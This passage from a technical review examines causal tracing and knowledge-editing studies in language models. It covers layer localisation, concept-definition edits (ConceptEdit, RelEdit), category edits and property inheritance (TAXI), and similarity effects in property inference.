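Even with noise on the same name, the layer can move when the wording changes. Benz and colleagues traced GPT-2 XL's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, using three prompts:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

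The lower two prompts in the table both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the model's clean states over the name are identical. The difference between layers 16 and 20 must therefore come from the words after the name or from the random noise, not from where the model stores the fact.

Rewording the prompt about the Space Needle's location moved the traced layer from 18 to 14. With both wordings, "Seattle" was already among the ten top-ranked tokens by layer 3, probably because both prompts ended with "downtown", which the model associates with Seattle. With "downtown" earlier in the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared so early, but tracing still identified layer 14.

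Benz and colleagues looked at only a few prompts and say the variability needs proper study. The traced layers tended to fall in the same broad region, but a spread of eight layers for one fact is larger than many of the differences a researcher might attribute to two kinds of knowledge.

### More than one set of layers can produce the answer

If many layers could supply a fact, it should be possible to find different sets of layers that each do the job. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for such sets in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026). They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the search works like this:

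1. **Find where processing of the name can stop.** The researchers copy the name's state at one layer into all higher layers, so that nothing further happens to it. They look for the lowest layer at which the model still answers "German".
2. **Skip the layers that the answer does not need.** They fill the skipped layers with states from "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which leads to "English". From the start of the model, they make the longest jump that still produces "German", then repeat from the layer they have reached.
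3. **Look for an alternative.** They run the search again without the upper limit from step 1, which allows it to find sets of layers deeper in the model.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Mean layer where processing of the name can stop | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Mean size of the set, counting the input embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Sets that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
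| Facts with an alternative set | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean size of the alternative set | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Mean layer where the alternative set ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Most facts needed several layers, which counts against the idea that each fact is stored in a single layer. The "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen better than Llama, where two thirds of the sets had no gaps. More important for localisation, the model could reach the same answer through a different and usually deeper set of layers for about four facts in five. In roughly a third of cases, joining the start of one set to the end of the other still produced the right answer.

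To recall the fact, the model sometimes needs information from layers before the one where a set ends, as well as the name's state at that layer. Replacing the name's state from that layer upwards broke the answer in over 99% of cases, so the state is necessary. But when the researchers supplied this state to the higher layers and filled all the lower ones with the other person's states, the answer still failed in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen.

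Hochman and colleagues use these results to explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If an answer requires several transformations of the name's state, an edit at any necessary stage can succeed, whether or not the weights there store the fact.

The researchers forced the model to use the alternative sets of layers, and they acknowledge that it may not use them in an ordinary run. The depth of these sets also depends on the method. Llama's ended at layer 13.9 on average when the skipped layers received the other person's states, but at layer 17.7 when they received a copy of the real subject's earlier state. On the other hand, the search did not try every combination of layers, so it may well have missed other sets.

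Some broad relations, such as which continent a place is on, needed fewer layers than more specific ones, such as where a company has its headquarters. This hints at a difference between general and specific knowledge, but both kinds of relation are facts about individual entities. The order of the relations by number of layers needed also differed between the two models and between the main and alternative sets.

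### Controls for comparing two kinds of knowledge

A study that compares instance-level facts with category membership, definitions or facts about kinds needs at least the following controls:

- The noise should fall on the same part of the prompt in both sets, either the subject or the relation words, and the two parts should come in the same order.
- Each question should appear in several wordings, and the difference between the two kinds of knowledge should exceed the spread between wordings of a single question.
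- The model should be equally confident of both sets of answers. When Park and Jo sorted facts by confidence, Llama 3's tracing peak rose from 72.6% of the lost probability in the least confident third to 85.9% in the most confident. LLaDA's rose from 17.7% to 31.0%. The peaks stayed in the same region, so unequal confidence is mainly a threat to comparisons of how strong an effect is.
- The answers should have the same length, or the analysis should allow for the difference. This is hardest for definitions.
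- Both sets should come from the same version of the model. *Moir* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, moved the tracing peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14.

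## Tracing and editing the concept "publisher" in Llama 2

In 2024, Wang, Mao and colleagues traced how Llama 2 handles two of the three prompts about Victoria University Press: category membership ("[instance] is a type of") and category definition ("The definition of publisher is"). They then rewrote the definitions of 452 concepts to see whether the model's answers about membership would change too. They did not trace the city prompt or any other instance-level fact.

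Both prompts test concept-level knowledge, although their labels, "instantial" for membership and "conceptual" for definitions, can make the result look like a contrast between facts about individuals and knowledge of categories.

### What the traces looked like

Wang and colleagues ran causal tracing on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the conversational version of the 32-layer Llama 2. They used the standard three runs and the usual noise strength, and averaged the results over the publishers in their dataset, which has about 20 instances per concept. They added a third prompt that names both the press and the category.

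| Prompt | Noise on | Early site | Late site |
|---|---|---|---|
| [instance] is a type of | the instance | mainly MLP | mainly attention |
| The definition of [concept] is | the concept | MLP and attention | MLP in the last few layers, attention in the middle layers |
| Whether [instance] is a type of [concept] | not clearly specified | attention in roughly the first ten layers | largest effect of any position |

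For the third prompt, Wang and colleagues write that the attention effect shifted to the "top ten layers". They must mean the ten nearest the input rather than the ten nearest the output, because they go on to credit attention "in earlier layers". On their project page, they also place the attention effect "within early few layers".

The membership trace resembles the one Meng and colleagues found for ordinary facts, as we would expect if models treated an entity's category like any other attribute of the entity. This is weak evidence, though, because Meng and colleagues traced those facts in GPT-2 XL, which has about a fifth as many parameters as Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues didn't trace ordinary facts in Llama 2 for comparison.

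The definition trace differs mainly in the extra attention at the early site. Wang and colleagues suggest this may reflect "the unique nature of concepts", with generalisation more closely tied to attention in the early layers.

### Whether the kind of knowledge explains the difference

The third prompt is the best reason to doubt that suggestion. "Victoria University Press is a type of" and "Whether Victoria University Press is a type of publisher" depend on the same knowledge, yet attention mattered in different layers for each. If the form of the question can move the attention effect that far, it could also explain the difference between the membership and definition traces.

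Word order could explain this. Unlike the membership prompt, the definition prompt puts the question before its subject, so attention can combine the two as soon as the model reaches "publisher". In the yes/no prompt, the press comes before the category, and the model has to combine the two to compare them. Early attention would help with both prompts, whatever kind of knowledge they involved. If this is right, "The headquarters of Victoria University Press is in" should also show more early attention than "Victoria University Press is in the city of". But word order may not be the whole explanation, because some of the prompts that Meng and colleagues traced also put the relation first, and on average attention had little effect at their early site.

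The choice of words to corrupt can have a similar effect. For ordinary facts about entities, *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) reports a significant effect in the early layers and a role for attention when noise is added to the relation words. Wei and colleagues also found more reliance on attention when noise was added there. Neither result involved definitions.

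The answers differ too. One is the single word "publisher", and the other is a much longer definition that begins "company that prints". Wang and colleagues define the indirect effect by the probability of the "target tokens" but do not explain how they combined the probabilities of a dozen tokens. If they multiplied them, the word hardest to predict would dominate the score. If they used only the first, the trace shows where the model computes its prediction of "company". And once "company that prints" is in the text, much of the rest is predictable without the information that the subject is publishers. They do not say which answer they scored for the yes/no prompt.

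The length of the subject is a less likely cause. In *RelEdit*, a later benchmark built on the same 452 concepts, Niu, Peng and colleagues (2025) report that a concept's name is usually three or four tokens long and an instance's name six or seven. Early attention has more tokens to combine when the name is longer. If length were the cause, the membership prompt should have shown more early attention than the definition prompt, but it showed less.

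The sample is also very small. The main text covers one concept, "publisher", and the appendix adds "school", for which Wang and colleagues report basically the same patterns. They describe the results in words and figures but don't give effect sizes or the probability of the answer in the clean run. Two concepts in one model could show that definitions sometimes produce a different trace, but not that they generally do. Wang and colleagues themselves call their investigation of how models represent concepts "cursory".

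No published study appears to have traced "is a type of" alongside other relations for the same entities. This would be easy to do by adding the same noise to the names of the same presses and changing only the end of the prompt, so that the correct completion is either the type or the city. Without that experiment, the claim that models recall category membership like any other fact rests on comparing results from different models, prompts and entities.

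### Rewriting 452 definitions

For the much larger editing experiment, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called ConceptEdit from DBpedia, a database that sorts things into a tree of classes. They started with 783 classes and kept the 452 that had instances, 8,767 in all. They took the definitions mostly from Wikidata, a related database, and checked them by hand.

Some of the instances are wrong. The list for "military person" includes the 27th Indiana Infantry Regiment and the Central African Republic Civil War. The researchers filtered out some errors of this kind by asking each model whether an instance belonged to its category. If a model answered no for every instance of a concept, it had to supply one of its own.

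Each edit gives a concept the definition of another concept. In an *intra* edit, both concepts belong to the same top-level branch of DBpedia. For example, "military person" might get the definition of "jockey", "someone who rides horses in horse racing or steeplechase racing". In an *inter* edit, the new definition comes from another branch, for example "place of any size, in which people live", the definition of "settlement". The researchers tested each edit separately and restored the model before making the next one.

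The comparison covered four methods. Fine-tuning trained a single MLP layer on the new definition by ordinary gradient descent. ROME and MEMIT changed MLP weights as they do for facts about entities, but with the concept as the subject. Prompting changed no weights and put the new definition in front of the question.

Three of the measures are also used in fact editing. *Reliability* is the share of the new definition's tokens that the model predicts correctly. *Generalization* is the same measure over 20 rewordings of the question. *Locality* is the share of predictions that the edit leaves unchanged when the model defines another concept, such as bacteria.

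The new measure is *Instance Change*, which concerns membership. The model sees two solved examples and then a question of the form "Whether Victoria University Press belongs to category publisher?", once before the edit and once after it. The score is

$$\mathbb{1}\big(I_{\theta}(t \in C) - I_{\theta_e}(t \in C^*)\big)$$

where t is the instance, C is the concept with its old definition, C\* is the concept with its new one, and θ and θₑ are the model's weights before and after the edit. I is 1 if the model answers yes and 0 if it answers no. Taken literally, the indicator function 𝟙 cannot be negative, but some of the reported averages are, so the score must be the plain difference. A change from yes to no counts as 1, no change as 0 and a change from no to yes as −1.

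The results for intra edits, with reliability first and Instance Change second, were as follows (in per cent):

| Model | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.18 / 17.70 | 86.47 / 23.01 | 51.07 / 3.32 | 88.26 / 4.42 |
| GPT-J | 100 / 19.25 | 99.20 / 14.16 | 99.83 / 13.05 | 88.41 / −18.14 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 / 0.66 | 92.46 / 32.74 | 91.18 / 30.75 | 89.20 / 3.76 |
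| Mistral 7B | 100 / 0.00 | 96.47 / 10.62 | 95.24 / 16.81 | 90.22 / 0.44 |

The benchmark has 8,767 instances, but the researchers apparently scored only one per concept. Every Instance Change figure for Llama 2 corresponds to a whole number of concepts out of 452. For example, 0.66% is 3 concepts and 32.74% is 148. With so few samples, the two-point gap between ROME and MEMIT on Llama 2 could easily be chance, but the gap between either of them and fine-tuning is far too large to be.

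The question also has a flaw that affects the concept the researchers traced. One of its two solved examples is whether FrancoAngeli, an Italian publisher, belongs to the category "publisher", with the answer yes. When "publisher" is the edited concept, this example indicates to the model that the old members still belong.

### Learning a definition without applying it

Fine-tuning taught Llama 2 the new definitions perfectly, by the reliability measure, but changed its answer about membership for only 3 concepts. ROME taught it the definitions slightly less well but changed its answer for 148.

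Reliability overstates how well the edits worked, because the model sees the correct earlier words of the definition when it predicts each new one. In one case with a perfect score, the target and the text that the model wrote by itself had little in common beyond their opening words. One was about the time when the sun is visible and the other about the baseball season. Wang and colleagues therefore had Llama 2 write its definitions freely and asked GPT-4 whether each was closer to the new definition, closer to the old one, or neither. (On a sample of 50, GPT-4 agreed with a graduate student in 47 cases.) For intra edits the counts were:

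| Method | Closer to new | Neither | Closer to old | Net membership answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 366 | 15 | 71 | 3 |
| Prompting | 302 | 11 | 139 | 17 |
| MEMIT | 264 | 66 | 122 | 139 |
| ROME | 202 | 66 | 184 | 148 |

The methods rank in almost the opposite order in the first and last columns of counts. The method that changed the most definitions changed the fewest membership answers, while ROME changed the fewest definitions and the most membership answers. Wang and colleagues do not report whether ROME's 148 changed membership answers belong to the same concepts as its 202 changed definitions. If many do not, the changes in definitions are very unlikely to have caused the changes in membership answers.

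ROME's design may have limited its performance. Its term for "[subject] is a" preserves an entity's category, but "publisher is a" is naturally followed by a definition, so the term works against the edit.

Fine-tuning changed 366 of Llama 2's definitions but only 3 of its membership answers. Separate storage of definitions and membership could explain this gap, but prompting suggests a different reading. When the new definition appeared in the prompt just before the question, with no change to the weights, Llama 2 still changed its answer for only 17 concepts. Separate storage cannot explain that failure. The model seems to disregard an absurd definition, or be unable to apply it, when asked about a press it already classifies as a publisher, and the same could be true after fine-tuning.

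The depth of the edit might also matter. Niu, Peng and colleagues report using the default settings of a common editing toolkit, which are layer 21 for fine-tuning Llama 2, layer 5 for ROME and layers 4 to 8 for MEMIT. Wang and colleagues used defaults from the same toolkit, so they probably edited the same layers. By layer 21, attention may already have collected from the word "publisher" the information the model uses to judge membership. An edit there could change the text of a definition without affecting that judgement, while an edit at layer 5 would affect both.

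This is only a guess, because the methods differ in more than depth. GPT-J also fits it poorly, because fine-tuning changed about 19% of its membership answers, more than ROME did, even though the later study's default for GPT-J was again layer 21 out of 28. Running ROME and fine-tuning at the same layer would be a fairer test.

Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for why methods like ROME and MEMIT change definitions well but membership poorly. They suggest that the traces could account for this, because attention plays a role and these methods do not edit it. But on Llama 2 these two methods changed far more membership answers than the others, and prompting had the same difficulty even though it edits no module. Tracing is also the wrong kind of evidence for this claim, because it predicted the success of edits poorly in Hase and colleagues' work.

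Edits worked about as well on concepts in the middle of the DBpedia tree as on the most specific ones. When Llama 2 wrote definitions freely, inter edits succeeded somewhat less often than intra edits (341 versus 366 successes for fine-tuning, and 169 versus 202 for ROME), although reliability was nearly the same for the two types of edit.

### Inference or damage

When a ROME edit causes Llama 2 to output that Victoria University Press is not a publisher, the model may have applied the new definition and ruled the press out. Alternatively, the edit may have damaged the model's stored knowledge of the word "publisher", so that it no longer identifies any publisher as one.

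Instance Change cannot distinguish them, since both lead the model to answer "no". The locality score, which was 92.75% for ROME on Llama 2, cannot distinguish them either, because it covers only the definitions of other concepts. A model could define bacteria as before and still have lost its knowledge of publishers, or its ability to answer membership questions in general.

The edit may have damaged the model's handling of the word "publisher". The membership question contains that word, so the model uses the altered weights when processing it. ROME set the new output of those weights to make one sentence, the definition, come out as desired. The method did not ensure that the word would still work, or work in a suitably revised way, in a yes/no question about a particular press. A cleaner test would use the completion prompt from the tracing experiment, "Victoria University Press is a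 type of", which does not contain the edited word. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Niu, Peng and colleagues scored edits that way.

*RelEdit* provides better evidence because it also tests members of the new category. Suppose an edit defines "island" as "athlete who plays American football". A model that applied this definition would answer that Saba is not an island and that the football player Adam Bisnowaty is one. A model with a damaged notion of "island" would answer no to both. Niu, Peng and colleagues call the test on new members *portability*. They also asked about unrelated pairs, such as whether Salyut 6 is a space station.

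They tested Llama 2 7B with the methods from the earlier study and with MICE, a method of their own that keeps the new definitions in an external memory and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. For inter edits, the results were (in per cent):

| Method | Still accepts old member | Accepts new member | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal result | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.40 | 4.20 | 88.50 |
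| ROME | 56.19 | 11.95 | 87.61 |
| MEMIT | 59.51 | 20.35 | 89.16 |
| Prompting | 93.81 | 30.31 | 85.84 |
| MICE | 86.58 | 36.08 | 87.31 |

After a ROME edit, the model still accepted old members almost five times as often as new ones. The percentages again correspond to whole numbers of concepts, with the model rejecting the old member for 198 and accepting the new member for only 54. Even if all 54 were among the 198, the model rejected both members for at least 144 concepts. So in at least 73% of the cases where the answer about the old member changed, the model still rejected the new member, which the new definition implies it should accept. For intra edits, the equivalent figure is at least 96 out of 184, or 52%.

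Some of the 54 acceptances may not be due to the edit either. The benchmark does not include how often the unedited model accepts the new members, but the fine-tuned model accepted 4.20% of these members despite predicting only 43% of the new definitions' tokens correctly. For intra edits, it accepted 11.06%, compared with 19.47% for ROME. The model probably accepts some members of related categories by mistake even without an edit.

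Most of ROME's effect on membership therefore looks like damage. The damage seems confined to the edited concept, because ROME left unrelated membership answers unchanged about as often as prompting did, and prompting cannot damage the model.

Prompting produced the opposite pattern. Given the new definition in the prompt, the model accepted 30% of the new members but still accepted almost all the old ones, as if the word had gained a second meaning. Because the test is hard even for a model that can read the new definition, the 12% for ROME and the 20% for MEMIT are less poor than they look beside an ideal of 100%. MEMIT may have produced some real inference. Its figures for inter edits imply that the model rejected both members for at least 91 of 183 concepts, but it may have answered both questions as the new definition requires for up to 92 others.

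The results in *RelEdit* are only partly comparable with those of the original study. *RelEdit* counts every "no" after the edit as a change, without subtracting the answer given before it. This is one reason prompting on GPT-J scores 0.44% for intra edits in *RelEdit* and −18.14% in ConceptEdit. *RelEdit* also uses a different variant of fine-tuning, which limits how far the weights can move. For intra edits on Llama 2, this variant reached a reliability of only 47%, while the original variant reached 100%. Yet the weaker variant turned 16% of the membership answers to no, against 0.66% for the stronger one. An edit that largely fails to teach the definition can therefore still produce a fair number of apparent membership changes, which is another reason not to treat Instance Change as evidence of inference.

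The third problem is that some models accept almost every candidate member. After editing with MEND, a method that uses a second network to compute the weight changes, GPT-2 XL accepted 99.8% of the old members and 98.2% of the new ones, so its high portability score is meaningless. The Llama 2 results are more informative because that model does reject some candidates.

Niu, Peng and colleagues also tested links between categories. After the edit to "island", they asked Llama 2 whether island belongs to the superclass "species", which in DBpedia includes athletes and all other people. For inter edits, the model gave the expected yes 49% of the time with ROME and 79% with prompting. These figures are hard to interpret, because someone who fully accepted that an island is a football player might still deny that an island is a species.

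One of their experiments suggests that changing a category's definition does not automatically change which members the model assigns to it, so membership has to be taught separately. When they used MEMIT to add three or five further edits about the new category and its members, the model rejected more old members and accepted more new ones, especially after inter edits. This evidence is not decisive, because the extra edits came close to giving the model the test answers.

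### Later editors on the same benchmark

Most later studies that use ConceptEdit test whether a model still functions after many successive edits. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) made up to 200 ROME edits in sequence to Llama 2 7B and also tested PRUNE, a method that limits the largest components of the accumulated weight change.

| Edits | ROME: definition learned | ROME: Instance Change | ROME: reasoning score | With PRUNE: definition learned | With PRUNE: Instance Change | With PRUNE: reasoning score |
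|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.15 | 25 | 75.13 | 75.66 | 25 | 89.38 |
| 50 | 55.42 | 12 | 20.67 | 56.51 | 8 | 85.15 |
| 100 | 28.25 | 10 | 12.29 | 46.22 | 20 | 90.78 |
| 200 | 10.14 | −8.99 | 0 | 35.82 | 32 | 72.90 |

As plain ROME edits accumulated, the model's reasoning collapsed and Instance Change fell below zero. General damage to the model therefore does not simply produce more "no" answers. This fits the evidence from *RelEdit* that a single ROME edit harms the edited concept rather than the whole model.

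With PRUNE, however, Instance Change was higher after 200 edits than after 20, although the model retained less than half as much of the definitions. The samples at the top of the table are small (25% of 20 edits is five concepts), but these figures are still hard to reconcile with the idea that membership answers follow from definitions.

The PRUNE paper concludes that conceptual knowledge is more abstract than factual knowledge and harder to edit. In its experiments, definitions did deteriorate faster than facts about entities. But definitions are also longer, and length alone made facts about entities harder to edit in Park and Jo's experiments, so the difference may be due entirely to length rather than abstractness.

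Newer editors have narrowed but not closed the gap. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced MOSE, which multiplies a weight matrix by a rotation instead of adding a change to it. After 4,000 successive edits, more than the number of concepts in ConceptEdit, Llama 3 8B scored 0.79 for reliability on ConceptEdit's inter edits and 0.99 on CounterFact. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.80 and almost 1.00. ROME and MEMIT had fallen to zero on both datasets. The comparison covers reliability, generalization and locality but not Instance Change, so it doesn't show whether, with a better editor, changing a concept's definition also changes which instances the model counts as members.

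MOSE could have allowed a more direct comparison of layers, because it selects layers to edit by how strongly each one responds to the knowledge in question. Xu and colleagues found that selecting layers this way worked better than editing a fixed layer, but they tested this only on CounterFact. They do not compare the layers MOSE selects for definitions with those it selects for facts about entities.

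Larger models do not clearly do better on membership either. When Niu, Peng and colleagues used ROME to make intra edits to Qwen2, the share of old members that the model rejected fell from 30% at 0.5 billion parameters to 19% at 7 billion, and the share of new members it accepted fell from 55% to 50%. These results do not fit their conclusion that performance on questions about instances tends to improve with size.

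The term "concept-level" is now also used for a different problem. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes it from Wang and colleagues and applies it to edits that teach a model to recognise a kind of thing in pictures, such as a musical instrument. An edit succeeds if the model can name new examples of the instrument. This does not show that the model's definition of the instrument has changed, or that editing the definition would change which things the model counts as examples of it.

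## Whether changing an entity's category changes its properties

An edit can also move an entity into a different category without changing the category's definition. If an edit makes a model treat the cobra as a kind of dog, will the model also answer that cobras bark?

Whether changing a cobra's category changes its properties depends on how the model stores information about cobras. It might store only that cobras are snakes and infer the rest from what it stores about snakes. Psychologists call this kind of inference, from a category to its members, *property inheritance*. In that case, editing the model to classify cobras as dogs should also change its answer about the sound they make from hissing to barking, without further training. Alternatively, the model might store "hisses" directly with "cobra", alongside "snake". The edit should then change only its answer about the cobra's category,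 and it should still answer that cobras hiss.

Most of the "entities" in these experiments are kinds, such as the cobra or the Labrador, rather than individuals like Victoria University Press. The knowledge involved is therefore category membership (a cobra is a snake) and facts about kinds (snakes hiss).

### 976 edits to Llama 2

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) is a hand-built benchmark that tests whether a subject's properties change when its category is edited. It has 41 categories, 164 subjects and 183 properties, in six groups: animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments. Each category has four subjects, two common ones such as the Labrador and two rare ones such as the Pekingese. Moving every subject to every other category in its group gives 976 edits. Each edit states only the subject's new category, not its new properties.

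For the edit that turns the cobra into a dog, *edit success* means the model now prefers "dog" to "snake" after "A cobra is a type of". *Consistency* covers the properties that the new category has and the old one lacks. Dogs and snakes share no properties in the benchmark's lists, so all the dog properties count here, including barking, fur and four legs. *Invariance* covers the properties that both categories share, so this edit has none to test. If the cobra became a fish instead, it should still hatch from an egg, have scales, have no legs and be wild.

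All the questions are multiple choice. The wrong options include the subject's old category or property and two to four random ones, so guessing gives about 25%. These are the results for Llama 2 7B (in per cent):

| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context instruction | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 3 | 98 | 78 | 100 | – |
| Invariance | 78 | 73 | 76 | 91 | 91 |
| Consistency | 14 | 23 | 43 | 47 | 86 |
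| Rough consistency expected if properties follow the category | – | 77 | 64 | 78 | – |

The last row is an estimate, not a result from Powell and colleagues. The unedited model picks the right property 78% of the time when the property is already true of the subject, so 78% is a reasonable guess at its consistency after fully adopting a new category. Where an edit fails, consistency should stay at 14%. For ROME, this gives 0.78 × 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.14, or about 0.64. If the model instead stores properties separately for each subject, consistency should stay near 14% for every method.

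ROME's 43% is roughly midway between the two predictions. Fine-tuning's score is much closer to the second, and even its small gain may not be inheritance. The unedited model scores 14%, which is below chance, because it tends to pick the old property, which is the true one. An edit that only erased "hisses" and left the model choosing at random would raise the score to about 25%. Erasure can't explain ROME's result as easily, because the model must often have picked a new property that the edit never mentioned.

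The results of the two weight-editing methods also contradict the first prediction. Fine-tuning changed nearly all the categories but few of the properties, while ROME changed fewer categories and more properties. The answers to property questions therefore can't depend only on the knowledge that completes "A cobra is a type of". The depth of the edit may matter, as it may have for edits to definitions, because the default settings probably apply fine-tuning at a much later layer than ROME. ROME also replaces a module's whole value vector for the subject, so it could remove a property such as hissing along with the category "snake".

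ROME's 78% may understate how easily a category can change, because ROME penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "[subject] is a", which works directly against a category edit. Powell and colleagues suspect that better settings would improve ROME's score.

*TAXI* compares rare and common subjects, which bears directly on storage by subject. Training data contains far more about Labradors than about Pekingese, so a model might store a Labrador's properties individually and infer a Pekingese's from its category. If so, rare subjects should inherit more of the new category's properties after an edit. They did, but the effect was small given that the common names are about ten times as frequent in a large training corpus. ROME's consistency was 45% for rare subjects and 40% for common ones, and the unedited model already had a gap of two points.

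### The same shortfall without an edit

The in-context instruction puts a sentence such as "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog" before the question and changes no weights. Even with the new category in the prompt, the model fails on about half of the properties that should change. Editing the wrong layer or module therefore can't explain the whole shortfall.

The model may handle the hypothetical badly, however it stores properties. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave much stronger models a causal premise and then a yes/no question that depended on it. When the premise agreed with what the models already knew, GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) were right at least 90% of the time. When it contradicted their knowledge, for example by stating that heavy rain makes deserts expand, their accuracy fell to near the 50% expected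 from guessing. These premises were about causes rather than categories, but they contradicted what the models knew in the same way that a barking cobra does.

The 47% might also be an overestimate. With the same instruction, the model scored 100% on reversed questions, such as completing "One type of dog is a", which is better than people did on the ordinary questions. Powell and colleagues suspect that the model was only repeating a name it had just seen. The word "dog" in the prompt could similarly help on the ordinary questions, because it makes "bark" more likely whatever the sentence is about. A useful control would be a sentence that mentions dogs without making the cobra one, such as "Imagine that a cobra was chased by a dog".

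The comparison with people is also slightly unfair. The 19 participants, who judged 100 items each, were told the rule: an imagined fish inherits the properties of fish, so a parrot that is a fish has scales and swims. Llama 2 got the premise without the rule. The participants' 86% shows that people can answer the questions when they know the rule, but not that they would reason this way unprompted.

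### What newer editing methods add

Later studies have mostly tested other kinds of facts, but they suggest that some of ROME's shortfall comes from the method. *STEAM* (Jeong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared edited facts with facts that a model already knew and that had the same answer. For example, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to London would be compared with known facts such as Big Ben's location in London. The hidden states for the edited fact followed a separate path through the layers. The probability of the new answer also rose sharply in the middle layers, whereas for known facts it rose gradually.

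If category edits work in the same way, ROME attaches the answer "dog" to the cobra without making the model's internal state for the cobra much like its state for a Labrador. The model would then attribute few dog properties to the cobra. Jeong and colleagues added a term to the edit that pulls the states towards those of known facts with the same answer. In GPT-J, this raised ROME's score on questions that require reasoning from the edited fact, but only from 32.4 to 37.0.

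Old knowledge may also survive an edit elsewhere in the network. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that after ROME and MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the last token still received information about the original answer from some attention heads in later layers. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT, and found that edits also often altered related knowledge that should have stayed the same.

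Training on many documents works better. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They then asked about indirect consequences, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Edits with AlphaEdit hardly changed the answers, but fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents changed them, as did a persuasive prompt chosen as the best of 20. I therefore suspect that Llama 2's 47% reflects the model's small size and the bare one-line instruction as much as how it stores knowledge.

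Document training would be a poor test of inheritance because the documents describe a world in which the claim and its implications are true. Documents claiming that cobras are dogs would almost certainly mention barking, so the model could learn from the text that cobras bark without inferring it from the category. "A cobra is a dog" is also the sort of blatant falsehood that Slocum and colleagues found hardest to implant robustly.

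### Similarity as well as category

*TAXI* counts an answer as correct only if it follows from the new category. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) question the assumption behind this rule in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They start from psychologist Steven Sloman's 1998 finding that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds.

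In their test, a model answers questions of the form "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that penguins are daxable?" The word "daxable" is meaningless, so the model can't have stored the answer for penguins or for birds. They used 2,016 true pairs of a category and a member, and 2,016 false pairs. Half of the false pairs were similar and half were dissimilar.

Rodriguez and colleagues measured similarity with word-sense vectors computed from text and with SPoSE, which uses human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. In SPoSE, similarity to "bird" is 0.92 for a bee, 0.87 for a gazelle, 0.82 for a penguin and 0.08 for a cabinet. A model that relied on similarity alone would therefore extend the property to bees before penguins.

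The four models were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They answered 79% to 90% of pairs correctly, depending on the model and on which measure supplied the false pairs. On average they mostly favoured "Yes" for members of the category, including dissimilar ones, and "No" for non-members. Within each group, however, more similar pairs got a higher probability of "Yes". When the two halves of the question named different made-up properties, the models correctly preferred "No" 83% to 98% of the time, so they were not just reacting to related nouns.

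Across all pairs, the probability of "Yes" had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 with SPoSE similarity and 0.26 to 0.42 with word-sense similarity. The SPoSE correlations probably overstate the role of similarity. SPoSE had no vectors for broad categories, so Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the vectors of each category's members, and this averaging itself tends to place members close to their category. The differences within each group are better evidence.

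Graded answers don't rule out a stored taxonomy, either, because "birds are daxable" is a generic statement, and generics allow exceptions, as "birds fly" does. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) found that two vision-language models, like children and adults, extended a new property to a particular bear most readily after a statement about "all bears", less after "bears" and least after "some bears". A model that gives a less certain answer for penguins might therefore still have stored the fact that they are birds. Repeating the test with "all birds are daxable" would help to separate uncertainty about whether the rule has exceptions from uncertainty about whether penguins are birds.

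### Distributed alignment search

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the model's internal state that these answers depend on. Instead of patching a whole state, *distributed alignment search* looks for a smaller part of it that plays one specific role. It works like this:

1. **Propose a variable.** The researchers assume that the model works out whether B is a kind of A, and that this determines its answer.
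2. **Pair up prompts.** The *base* prompt might ask about birds and orchids, where the answer is "No", and the *source* prompt about birds and robins, where it is "Yes". Only the nouns differ.
3. **Learn a rotation.** At one layer and one token, the state is a list of thousands of numbers, and no single number need represent the variable. A rotation re-expresses the state along new axes. Training finds a rotation, and a set of the new axes, for which the next step changes the answer as it should.
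4. **Swap.** The values on those axes in the base run give way to the values from the source run, and the model continues from there:

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{\top}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

Here R is the rotation, and m is 1 for the axes to swap and 0 for the rest. In the example, the model should now answer "Yes" about orchids.

5. **Score on new pairs.** The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of unseen pairs for which the swap produces the answer that the proposed variable predicts.

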